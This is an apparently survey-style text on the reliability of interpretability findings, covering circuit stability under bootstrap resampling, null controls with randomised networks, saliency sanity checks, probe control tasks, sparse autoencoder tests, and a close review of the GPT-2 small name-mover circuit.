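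Circuits vary with the data too, although papers usually report them as if they were fixed. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured how much the effect of patching a single connection varies across prompts. In GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation was often about half the mean. With a fast gradient-based approximation, which most circuit searches need because exact patching is slow, it often exceeded the mean.

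Méloux and colleagues then repeated whole circuit searches on 100 bootstrap samples. They drew each sample from the original prompts with replacement, so some prompts appeared more than once and others not at all. They measured overlap as the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. The average overlap was 0.56 for the bootstrap samples, compared with 0.79 for newly generated datasets and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts.

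I would not rely on the comparison between these averages, which seems to show that paraphrasing matters less than resampling, contrary to the other work on templates. The averages cover different tasks, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the prompts for subject–verb agreement, the task on which Wu, Tonin and Cevher found two separate groups of circuits.

Changing the search settings had a larger effect. Méloux and colleagues compared two circuits from the same Llama model for a task about completing a range of years. The two searches differed in how they combined scores across prompts (median or sum) and in the value that replaced patched activations. The circuits had 10 and 28 connections and shared three, an overlap of 0.086. They reproduced the model about equally well, each giving a different output from the model on roughly a fifth of inputs.

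Some of this variation comes from the search method and can be reduced. Wu, Tonin and Cevher developed a more accurate way to score connections. The resulting circuits were at least as stable under resampling as those from a leading existing method, but they still depended on templates.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. The average overlap is useful to report, but this threshold is strict for small circuits. Two seven-connection circuits that share six connections have an overlap of 6/8, or 0.75, and several circuits in the study were that small. The measure also counts all connections equally, regardless of their importance. Reporting how often each connection appears across the samples would show whether a stable core exists.

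### Other training runs and other models

The findings so far concern a single trained model. To extend a finding about one head to a retrained copy, a researcher must first decide which head in the copy corresponds to the original. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so "head 3 in layer 5" may have unrelated functions in the two models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists several ways in which heads could correspond: by function, position in the network, when they develop in training, connections to other components, or the geometry of their weights. A finding may generalise in one of these ways but not another.

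Trott tested two of them on heads that attend to the previous token, using nine training runs for each of four sizes of the Pythia language models. The heads appeared at a very consistent time, after about 1,000 training steps (roughly 2 billion tokens) in every size, though somewhat earlier in larger models. Their layer varied more, especially between sizes. The claim that Pythia models develop previous-token heads early in training is therefore much better supported than a claim about which layer they are in. Trott measured only attention weights, so the result does not show what these heads contribute.

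How far a reading generalizes depends on the layer. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) found that attention patterns in the middle layers were the hardest to match between retrained models, and that longer prompts made the matches worse. Brunner and colleagues found that within one model, BERT, a position's vector depends less and less on its own word in later layers, which is another reason to report the layer.

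A comparison between model families also depends on which score is used. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, ran the same search on two tasks in each of several families. Judged by patching, all twelve circuits recovered at least 0.91 of the model's behaviour. Setting everything outside the circuit to zero instead gave scores from 0.24 for Gemma-2-2B to 1.00 for Phi-2, both on the indirect-object identification task. The method therefore appears to work equally well on every family under the first test, but to fail on Gemma under the second.

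The same holds for explanations of images. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) trained three convolutional networks to classify chest X-rays and measured how much their heat maps changed between an early and a late stage of training. They used only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages, so changes in the maps could not be due to corrected mistakes. The table gives the average overlap between the areas highlighted at the two stages, where 1 means no change.

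| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ both build heat maps from gradients but weight the gradients differently. InceptionV3 has the most stable explanations under LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 has the most stable under Grad-CAM++. ResNet50V2 comes last under both, so Elangovan and Ting overstate the change when they call it a complete reversal. They are still right that any claim about the stability of a network's explanations must name the method. They tested only convolutional networks and these two related methods. A heat map can also be stable while highlighting the wrong area.

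### When a narrow scope is enough

Trott separates research that describes one particular model from research that aims at general laws. Other seeds and model families don't matter for the first kind. Suppose a company runs one fixed model and always wraps the user's text in the same template. An engineer who wants to know why the model mishandles dates needs results for that model and template. The engineer should still vary the dates and their positions, because users will, and should repeat the test after any further training.

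A narrow result is also enough to refute a general claim. One sound counterexample would disprove the claim that necessity, decodability and same-prompt repair together guarantee that a head's activation will transfer, even though Quirke's full test covered only about half of the combinations. A failed transfer is a sound counterexample only if the test could have detected a success, so the gaps in the positive controls are more serious than the gaps in coverage.

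A finding needs broader evidence when it is used under new conditions. People write jailbreaks to differ from the prompts that developers have tested, so an internal detector for harmful requests has to work on wordings that nobody used to build it. A finding about one model can suggest where to look in another, but engineers have to repeat the measurement on the new model before relying on it.

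## Testing for failure: controls that should find nothing

A null control repeats a measurement where the claimed structure is absent, for example in a network with random weights. A sound method should find nothing there. In the best-known case, from neuroscience, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner in 2009, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran an analysis that was standard at the time. The analysis picked out places in the salmon's brain whose signal appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many places without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability research has this problem and some deeper ones.

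### Four failure modes

The paper separates four failure modes, which call for different checks.

| Failure mode | How it shows | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result changes with the seed, the sample of inputs or the settings, or it is the best of many attempts | Resampling, repeated runs, correction for the number of tests |
| Misspecification: even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits poorly | Much of the behaviour stays unexplained, even on the inputs used in the search | Report the error that remains, and try a richer kind of explanation |
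| Non-identifiability: incompatible explanations fit equally well | A second search returns a different explanation with the same score | Look for rivals on purpose, then intervene where they disagree |
| Mismatch between the number and the claim | The number stays high when the claimed structure is absent | Null controls |

Non-identifiability is easy to miss because competing explanations can all score perfectly. In the paper's minimal example, a network copies its input, 0 or 1, into two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Each component reproduces the output on every input when the other is fixed at 0. More data or a preference for small circuits won't separate these two explanations, but interventions will. Setting A to 1 while the input is 0 makes the network output 1, but the explanation that includes only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead refutes the explanation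 that includes only A. Only the circuit with both components predicts the output under both interventions.

### How to build a null control

The researcher first decides what to destroy. This choice determines which alternative explanation the control can test.

| What to destroy | What remains | If the score remains too, it may come from |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | The architecture and the input | The words themselves, or the wiring |
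| All weights except the embeddings | Trained word vectors | Information already in the embeddings |
| The weights of one block | The rest of the model | Other blocks |
| The labels, by shuffling | The activations | A flaw in the evaluation, such as texts shared between training and test sets |
| The order of the input | The set of words | Word content without syntax |
| The axes, by a random rotation | All distances and angles | The space as a whole, not single neurons |

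A badly chosen null is useless. A linear probe can undo a rotation by rotating its own coefficients, so its accuracy would hardly change, whatever the layer represents. Rotation suits claims about individual neurons. (Rewriting a model without changing its function is the opposite kind of test, since there the number ought to stay the same.)

Next, the researcher reruns the whole analysis on the altered version, including any tuning and any choice of layer. Someone who reports the best of 12 layers in the trained model must also take the best of 12 in each randomised one. If T is the score on the real model and B the number of randomised versions, then

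p = (1 + number of randomised versions that score T or more) / (B + 1)

With B random-weight versions of the network, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 versions and 0.0099 for 100. Making these versions takes little compute because random weights need no training.

A small p-value shows only that the score lies outside the range of the null. If randomised networks all score between 0.700 and 0.702 and the trained one scores 0.710, the p-value will be as small as the number of randomised networks allows, yet training added less than one percentage point. The report should therefore give the difference in the original units beside the p-value.

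The last step is to correct for the number of tests. With a threshold of 0.05, 100 tests of effects that don't exist give five false alarms on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one no greater than 0.05 × rank/m, and accepts that result and all those before it. This is meant to keep false findings to about 5 per cent of the accepted results.

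Correcting for multiple tests also affects how many randomised versions are needed. BERT-base has 12 layers plus its embeddings, so testing all 13 separately gives a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0038. A hundred randomised versions cannot produce a p-value that low; at least 259 are needed. Comparing the best layer of the trained model with the best layer of each randomised version is a single test, for which 100 are more than enough.

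### Reading sentiment from an untrained BERT

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies a deliberately careless analysis to a BERT model with random weights. For each of 300 IMDb sentences, it averages the token vectors in each layer. It then computes the principal components of these averages and correlates each component with the sentiment label. Several components pass p < 0.05. With 300 sentences, a correlation of about 0.11 passes, although it accounts for little more than 1 per cent of the variation. If, for illustration, there were 20 components in each of 13 layers, an average of 13 of the 260 tests would pass by chance, and the Bonferroni correction would require a correlation of about 0.21. According to the paper, its correlations should disappear under correction.

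A probe trained on the same random network also predicts sentiment better than chance, even after correction for multiple tests. This is probably because the random network still gives each word the same vector every time. The vector for "awful" is meaningless, but a probe can learn to associate it with negative texts. So a probe can decode sentiment from a network that hasn't learned to represent it.

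The paper's appendix therefore compares trained models with 100 randomised versions in three probing experiments. In the sentiment experiment, which used 1,000 sentences, every layer of pretrained BERT did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the randomised versions. This doesn't show that BERT has learned nothing about sentiment, because the gap between the pretrained and randomised models grew in later layers and a larger sample might make it significant. In the part-of-speech experiment, which used 500 sentences, only the middle layers did significantly better than the randomised versions.

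The third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160M. The randomised versions of the model kept the trained embeddings. The embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in location, and the output of the last random block still explained about 38 per cent. The trained layers did better than the random ones, by about 25 standard deviations at the end of the network, but the paper describes the improvement as slight. Most of the geographic information that a probe recovers from the last layer was already in the embeddings.

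### Saliency maps on randomised image classifiers

Adebayo and colleagues (2018) ran this kind of control on image heat maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of the classifier Inception v3 with random ones in 17 stages, starting at the output, and compared the map at each stage with the original. Plain gradient maps changed, and so did maps from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed the test because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies GradCAM maps by guided backpropagation maps, failed in the same way.

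For integrated gradients and gradient × input, the result depended on how the maps were compared. A bird in the photograph stayed visible after many blocks had been randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar, but the rank correlation of the signed values fell to zero almost at once. The measures differ because both methods multiply gradients by the input. Suppose four pixels have values 0, 0, 1 and 1. Gradients of 0.3, −0.8, 0.5 and −0.2 give a map of 0, 0, 0.5 and −0.2. New random gradients of −0.6, 0.1, −0.4 and 0.7 give 0, 0, −0.4 and 0.7. The last two pixels stand out in both maps, but the third now counts against the answer and the fourth counts for it.

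Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. Such a network can only guess on new images. The gradient maps changed substantially, but guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced very similar pictures. Adebayo and colleagues explain this similarity for a network with a single convolutional layer, where the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active. That pattern is constant in uniform regions and changes at edges, so the edges appear whatever the weights are.

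Later papers confirmed some of these results and qualified others. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found that gradient × input still showed the bird whichever layer of VGG-19 was randomised, while a modified version, CGI, stopped showing it when any layer was randomised. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that every method it tested that leaves the gradients unmodified, including DeepLift, responded to random weights, and that the effect of randomisation depends on how one draws the new weights. The evidence against guided backpropagation is therefore stronger than the evidence against methods that multiply by the input.

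### Control tasks for probes

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) kept the network and replaced the labels. Their main task was to predict parts of speech, with 45 possible tags, from the activations of ELMo, a BiLSTM language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "ran" had the same meaningless tag in every sentence. Shuffling the tags separately for each occurrence would have left nothing to learn. A probe can succeed at the control task by recognising each word and memorising its tag, and its accuracy measures how well it does this. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

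| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the accuracy of the one with 1,000 hidden units is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because that probe could have achieved nearly the same result by memorising words. Dropout, the most common way of restraining such probes, didn't reliably help. In a second task, identifying the word that each word depends on grammatically, the large probe did slightly better on the control (93.0 per cent) than on the real task (92.3).

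Control tasks can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes reached 96.6 per cent on ELMo's second layer and 96.3 per cent on an untrained BiLSTM, so by accuracy alone the second layer seems to have learned almost nothing about parts of speech. But control accuracies were about 65 per cent for the second layer and 76 per cent for the untrained network, giving selectivities of 31.4 and 20.6. Words are harder to recognise from the second layer, yet the probe tags them just as well. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe must rely on something other than word identity. That inference is reasonable, but selectivity measures how easily a probe can memorise rather than how much grammar a layer contains.

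### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Language models usually write the descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, and researchers score these descriptions automatically. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested the scores on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on each model and on randomised copies, some of which kept the trained embeddings, and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model described each feature from texts on which it was active, then used the description to judge which marked tokens had activated it. For the largest model, the scores from the trained model and its randomised copies overlapped.

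In a further control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred, so "cat" never had the same vector twice. The scores fell almost to chance. High scores therefore depend on each token having a consistent vector, and even a completely random transformer preserves that consistency. A feature active only on "cat" is easy to describe and recognise, whether or not the network has learned anything.

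Another measure, the entropy of a feature's activity over tokens, did separate the trained models from the randomised ones. It is 0 bits if the feature responds to one token and 3 bits if it responds equally to eight. Entropy rose with depth in trained models, as one would expect if later features are more abstract, and tended to stay lower in randomised models. But it was also high in the control with inconsistent embeddings, where the features meant nothing, so high entropy is a sign of abstraction only if the features' descriptions also score well.

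The paper was originally called *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and its new title fits the evidence better. Heap and colleagues claim only that average scores can't show that autoencoders found what trained models have learned. They explicitly do not claim that autoencoders miss it. The scores also don't overlap in every model. The gap between trained and random transformers was wider in small models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that such scores separated the two in transformers with one layer.

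*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomises the autoencoder instead of the model. It mainly compares fully trained autoencoders with versions that have some parts held at or near random values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a concept with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts.

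The restriction leaves training more freedom than it might seem. The version that came closest overall had to keep each feature direction at a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A direction can meet that limit with 0.8 times the random start plus 0.6 times any perpendicular direction, so training can still determine 36 per cent of its squared length. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the score for editing facts fell from above 0.7 to about 0.6. When they froze the encoder instead, only about 30 per cent of features scored above 0.7 for interpretability. These measures therefore distinguish a trained autoencoder from a truly random one, but the gap is smaller than it should be.

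The concept detection test fails more clearly. At one setting, autoencoders with completely frozen directions scored 0.70, the same as trained ones. The test picks the best of 73,728 dictionary features for each concept, and with so many candidates, some will match by chance. This is the same multiple-comparisons problem as in the salmon study, and a larger dictionary makes it worse.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data with 3,200 known features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, three of the four autoencoder designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all of them common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. A null control can't show whether an autoencoder misses true features, because it contains none.

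### Attention maps after shuffling

Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) set out to study how language models represent abstraction, such as the relation between "Labradoodle" and "dog", but wrote *LLMs Explain't* about why their methods failed. In one experiment, they shuffled token embeddings, added noise to the attention scores or swapped positions. They report that the resulting attention maps still looked linguistically structured.

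If so, a map that looks linguistic is poor evidence that a head tracks a linguistic relation. But they give no numbers, and the people who judged that the maps "looked structured" knew which ones they had altered. Bolukbasi and colleagues avoided this problem by having people judge their sets of sentences blind. Shuffling the words should also leave some heads unaffected. A head that always attends to the previous position will produce the same map for any text, and the control would then correctly show that the map reflects position. A stronger version would compare the attention between related words, such as "Labradoodle" and "dog", with the attention between unrelated words at the same distance, before and after shuffling.

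Abdelhalim and colleagues explain the result by a loss of token identity. They found that the cosine between a token's vector and its original embedding had dropped substantially by the middle layers. As they argue, the assumption that a position stands for its word holds less well in deeper layers, but the falling cosine isn't good evidence for this. A rotation would also lower the cosine without losing any information, and Brunner and colleagues could still identify most of the original tokens from BERT's last-layer vectors.

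### Predicting properties from shuffled lists

The other experiment in *Prediction is not Explanation* (Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues, 2025) concerns property inference, which uses a mapping from a concept's word embedding to predict what people associate with the concept (a raven is a bird, the sun is bright). It uses BERT's input embeddings and three datasets of human judgements. The McRae and Buchanan datasets list the features of each concept, and the Binder dataset contains ratings of each concept on 62 scales. Predictions are scored by F1 on the ten highest-ranked features for McRae and Buchanan, and by rank correlation for Binder.

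In the shuffled control, each concept keeps its number of features, but the features are random. The ceiling is the score from predicting a table from itself. This score is low for the lists because most of their features belong to only one or two concepts.

| Collection | Real features | Ceiling, real | Shuffled features | Ceiling, shuffled | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
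| Buchanan | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Binder | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.01 |

In Abdelhalim and colleagues' own table, the shuffled features score between a third and about two-fifths as high as the real ones, which contradicts their statement that the shuffled features reached "nearly the same scores". Herasimchyk and colleagues instead compared the shuffled score with its own ceiling. The two are close for McRae (0.10 and 0.13), but for the other two collections the shuffled score is only about half its ceiling. Real features reach 82 to 93 per cent of theirs.

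A mapping tested on new words can't have learned which random features those words were assigned, so the shuffled score must come from regularities in the table as a whole, such as some features being more common than others. Subtracting that score from 0.25 leaves 0.15 that may reflect information about particular concepts, and even this shows only that the properties are decodable.

Abdelhalim and colleagues make a similar claim about a second measure, the share of a concept's ten nearest neighbours that the mapping gets right, calling the shuffled scores competitive. For McRae, the score is 0.37 with real features and 0.19 with shuffled ones. The evaluation used ten folds, so each McRae test set has about 54 concepts, and picking ten neighbours at random from the other 53 would score 0.19 on average. The same calculation gives 0.02 for Buchanan and 0.19 for Binder, which match their shuffled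 scores (the real ones are 0.18 and 0.56). This match suggests that the neighbours came from within each fold. If so, the shuffled features scored no better than chance, which is the result a control should give.

Another control replaced each concept's categories with random ones, so that a raven might be labelled a fruit and a building. The McRae score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23, and Abdelhalim and colleagues conclude that the mapping is insensitive to meaning. But most of the score depends on features that the control left intact, because a concept has 13.4 features on average and only some of them are categories (three for "raven"). A fair test would have scored the categories alone.

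In the most damaging control, Herasimchyk and colleagues replaced each Binder rating with a meaningless but regular value, the difference in length between the concept word and the name of the scale, so "dog" scored 2 for "taste". The rank correlation was 0.71, against 0.74 for real ratings. They suspect that the many ties are responsible. Another likely reason is that scales with long names get high values for almost every concept, so one can predict much of the ranking without knowing the concept. Real ratings may also share a common profile, so the 0.74 needs to be compared with the score of a mapping that always predicts the average ratings. On nearest neighbours, the meaningless values scored only 0.30, against 0.56 for real ratings, so the rank correlation is partly at fault.

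### What a control cannot settle

A random network can still carry information about its input. Adebayo and colleagues cite work in which untrained networks, fitted to a single image, remove noise from it or fill in missing parts. Heap and colleagues allow that an autoencoder trained on a random transformer may be faithfully describing the simple computation the network performs. When a reading does no better on a trained network than on a random one, the information may still be present, but there is no evidence that training put it there. That evidence is essential for a claim about what the model learned, though not for an engineer who only wants to detect sentiment from a layer.

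The conclusion also depends on the choice of null. Heap and colleagues found that copies of Pythia with random weights, matched in scale to the trained weights, resembled the trained model more than Pythia at its actual initialization did. Guessing is usually the easiest baseline to beat, and a null that preserves more of the model is a harder test. In Quirke's control for the transfer of addition, both prompts already required the same operation. This tested an alternative explanation that a comparison with random weights would have missed.

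Passing a null does not establish a claim either. A program that used a network's weights to seed a random-number generator would pass the weight test because its map would change whenever the weights did, but its maps would be noise. Plain gradients also pass, but they can miss an input whose effect has levelled off. Patching a chosen direction can have a much larger effect than patching random ones and still work through a route that the model does not normally use. In the network with components A and B, either component alone reproduces every output, which a randomly wired network generally would not do. Both one-component explanations would therefore pass the null even though they are wrong.

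## Writing the statement and judging someone else's

A reading can pass every null control and still be wrong, so readers need to see the claim next to everything that supports it. A short written statement can show both together, with one entry for the claim and one for each of the five parts.

| Entry | What to write |
|---|---|
| Claim | One sentence, its level (association, intervention or counterfactual) and the estimand |
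| Operator | Reading point, transformation, replacement value or baseline, averaging, output measure |
| Assumptions | Each condition that links the number to the claim, with the evidence for it or the word "untested" |
| Invariances | Changes that should leave the number alone, and whether they do |
| Scope | The inputs, positions, components, training runs and models tested |
| Failure modes | The likeliest ways for the claim to be false despite the number, and the result of checking each |

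An entry can say "untested", but it can't be blank. The third entry serves the same purpose as Lin and Liu's disclosure norm, and the first, second and fourth cover what Yao, Li and Liu want researchers to specify.

### A heat map offered as the reason

Suppose a paper prints the film review with "waste" shaded dark red and the caption "The model called this review negative because of 'waste'". The shading shows the weights of one attention head in a transformer.

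| Entry | What the paper can write |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model called this review negative because of "waste" (counterfactual). Estimand: the change in the score when a neutral word replaces "waste" |
| Operator | The attention weight from the last position to the position of "waste" in one named head of layer 8, without averaging: 0.7 |
| Assumptions | The vector at that position still mainly represents "waste": untested. Later layers use what the head copies from there: untested |
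| Invariances | Rescaling queries and keys leaves the weight alone. With values of 64 numbers, a review of 66 or more tokens allows other weights with the same head output |
| Scope | One review, one head, one trained model |
| Failure modes | The position is an attention sink; another path settled the verdict; the vector carries the surrounding words. All unchecked |

The paper's code is enough to fill in the operator and the scope. But the paper has no evidence for the assumptions and has not ruled out any of the failure modes, and it would need both to justify the word "because". The defensible caption is "At the last position, this head gives 70 per cent of its attention to the position of 'waste'".

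To keep the stronger caption, the researchers could replace "waste" with several neutral words and report how far the score moves. The heat map may have suggested which word to replace, but the experiment doesn't otherwise use it. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, cite an earlier argument by Leavitt and Morcos that attention heat maps often serve as descriptive aids, not as testable claims. They want claims about a model's internals to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and their summary table marks attention as failing on all three counts. That is fair for the usual caption, which makes no prediction, but the weights themselves are reproducible because anyone can recompute them.

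### What Wang and colleagues observed in head 9.9

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied the indirect object identification task, in which GPT-2 small should end a sentence about Mary and John with the name that isn't repeated. They described a circuit of 26 attention heads and called three of them, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, name movers. The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero. Their main output measure was the logit difference, the raw score of the correct name minus that of the other name. It averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the correct name in 99.3 per cent of prompts.

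| Observation | Result for the three heads | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Attention from the last position | Average weight of 0.59 on the correct name | The heads attend mostly to that name |
| Direct effect on the output | Replacing what each head sends to the output causes a large drop in the logit difference | The heads favour the correct name |
| Copy score | Above 95 per cent, against less than 20 per cent for an average head | Their weights can copy names |
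| Ablation of all three together | The logit difference falls by 5 per cent | On these prompts, the model can do without them |

Wang and colleagues measured a head's direct effect by taking its activations from a prompt with three unrelated names and inserting them only on the paths from that head to the output that pass through no other attention head. For the copy score, they took the vector at a name's position after the first feedforward network and passed it through the head's value and output matrices, as if the head attended only to that position. They then counted how often the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens.

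"Name mover" is a label for the first three rows together. Attention alone would not justify it, because heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to the names but lower the scores of the names they attend to. Wang and colleagues call these heads negative name movers.

The second and fourth rows are easy to confuse. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, which applies a framework for judging claims about circuits, states that removing head 9.9 alone lowers the logit difference by about 1.2 points. But removing all three heads lowers it by 5 per cent, which is only about 0.18 points. The 1.2-point figure is probably a direct effect, which leaves out any compensation by later heads.

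| Entry | Head 9.9 |
|---|---|
| Claim | On these prompts, the head's direct contribution raises the correct name's score relative to the other name's (intervention) |
| Operator | Average change in the logit difference at the last position when activations from a prompt with three unrelated names replace the head's own on its direct paths to the output |
| Assumptions | The replacement removes information about the names and little else: plausible, since both prompts share a template |
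| Invariances | Matched rescaling of the head's weight matrices leaves the effect alone. Other names, places and objects should too, and the average covers many random choices of them |
| Scope | GPT-2 small as OpenAI released it; 15 templates; names of one token |
| Failure modes | Later heads compensate, so the direct effect overstates the loss from removing the head: confirmed. Repeating the correct name misleads the circuit: confirmed |

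The nickname "name mover" is harmless alongside this statement, but without the statement readers may think that the model needs the head, or that the head does the same job in all text.

### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues were surprised that the model still worked without its name movers. They measured direct effects again after the removal and found other heads that now promoted the correct name. They called the eight strongest of these heads "backup name movers". Before the removal, only four of the eight closely resembled name movers. Two of the others attended equally to both names and copied both.

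Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, looked for such heads systematically. They ablated each head other than the three name movers twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers removed, and ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. A documented backup ranked above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with about 67 per cent for the best ranking based only on the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the 94 per cent figure fell to 40, so the growth depended on which heads were missing and not just on how much their removal disturbed the model.

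Gong and colleagues also prove that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant head can have the same activations, gradients and ablation effects in the intact model. A list of important heads compiled from single ablations may therefore omit a head that would matter if another failed. In their experiment, removing the name movers lowered the margin by 0.28 from 2.57, or 11 per cent rather than 5 per cent. They used different prompts and set heads to zero, while Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with an average.

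*Copy Suppression* (2023) found two mechanisms behind the compensation. Without the name movers, backup heads attend more to the correct name and copy it more. The negative heads also attend to it less and so suppress it less, which doesn't require any backup component.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, extend this idea and question whether the backups switch on. They vary the strength λ of an upstream signal, where 1 is its normal value, 0 removes it and −1 reverses it, and fit a later component's contribution to the answer with a straight line:

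E(λ) = own + γλ

Suppose that own is 0.3 and γ is −0.3. The component always responds to the signal in the same way, but it contributes 0 in the normal model and 0.3 when the signal is gone, so it looks like a backup that has switched on. Ordinary ablation compares only these two points, so it can't distinguish a linear response from a switch. Ahmad and colleagues mainly studied true-or-false judgements in four larger models, where 68 of 81 components had a reliable slope and the lines predicted the results at intermediate doses well. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach followed the line, all with negative slopes. "Backup" is therefore a good description of what happens after an ablation, but that behaviour is weak evidence that training made these heads to be spares. Wang and colleagues had speculated that it did, and suggested dropout (randomly disabling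 parts of the network during training) as the cause.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that compensation also occurs on ordinary text, across model sizes and families, though it was imperfect because ablating a head usually still left a small loss.

### Other prompts, other heads and another model

Wang and colleagues used their circuit to design prompts that should confuse the model. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the clause in which John gives something away, so that both names occurred twice. The model then preferred the wrong name 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When they added an extra "John" instead, as a control, it did so 0.4 per cent of the time. The experiment supports their account of the model, in which detecting a repeated name matters a great deal, but the account is incomplete. Their three-step algorithm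 finds all the names, removes those that occur twice and outputs the one that remains. It would have no name left to output for these prompts, yet the model still preferred the right name about three times in four.

The circuit has gaps on the original prompts as well. With everything else ablated, it keeps 87 per cent of the logit difference. But Wang and colleagues also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. Removing some of these sets left the logit differences of the circuit and the model 3.09 apart, nearly as much as the full model's original logit difference.

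*Same behavior, different mechanism* tested which heads are enough to carry the answer in GPT-2 small. The smallest sufficient set is three S-inhibition heads, which come before the name movers and steer them away from the repeated name. It contains no name movers. A set needs a score of 0.9 to count as sufficient, and no single head scored above 0.073. The result is compatible with the claim that head 9.9 copies the name, since the earlier heads determine which name it copies, but it rules out the claim that 9.9 decides the answer.

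*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reproduced the circuit in GPT-2 Medium, again with heads that attend to names and copy them. That model's negative head seems to behave differently, lowering the score of the repeated name without counteracting the other heads. So the general scheme carries over to at least one larger model, though a particular type of head may play a different role there.

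### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can go through the entries in order. The claim comes first because it determines how much the other answers have to support.

| Question | A bad answer | Usual verdict |
|---|---|---|
| What is the claim, and what result would count against it? | "This head encodes sentiment", with no result that would refute it | Narrow the claim; reject it if no version is testable |
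| Could somebody else recompute the number? | "We ablated the head", without the replacement value or output measure | Ask for these details and a rerun with a second replacement value |
| What connects the number to the claim? | "The circuit keeps 87 per cent of performance", as proof that the model has no other mechanism | Narrow "the circuit" to "a circuit" |
| Does the number survive changes that leave the behaviour alone? | A ranking of heads by raw gradient length | Ask for a recomputation on rescaled weights |
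| Where has the result held? | Twenty names in one template, reported as a fact about language models | Narrow the claim to that template and model |
| What else could produce this number? | "Much better than guessing" | Ask for a null control that keeps more of the model |

A reader should accept a claim if the evidence supports the sentence as written, so modest evidence is enough for a modest claim. A reader who asks for a test should name the experiment and say which result would change the verdict. For example, "Replace 'waste' with neutral words in 200 reviews, and drop 'because' from the claim if the score moves no more than when random words are replaced" is a better request than "Do more ablations." A reader should reject a claim if the evidence contradicts it or if no possible evidence could.

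Claims about head 9.9 illustrate all four verdicts. A reader should accept the claim in the filled-in statement and narrow "Head 9.9 copies names" to the prompts tested. "Head 9.9 performs the copying step of the algorithm" needs evidence from an interchange intervention with a stated causal model. The reader should reject "GPT-2 small cannot complete these sentences without head 9.9", because the model still completes them with all three name movers removed.

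Matching published labels is weak support for a new explanation, particularly if a language model wrote it, because the explanation can match them without anyone having examined the network again. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a GPT-5 answer about this circuit that lists the "canonical" heads from the literature and credits the work to Anthropic, although Wang and colleagues did it at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley.

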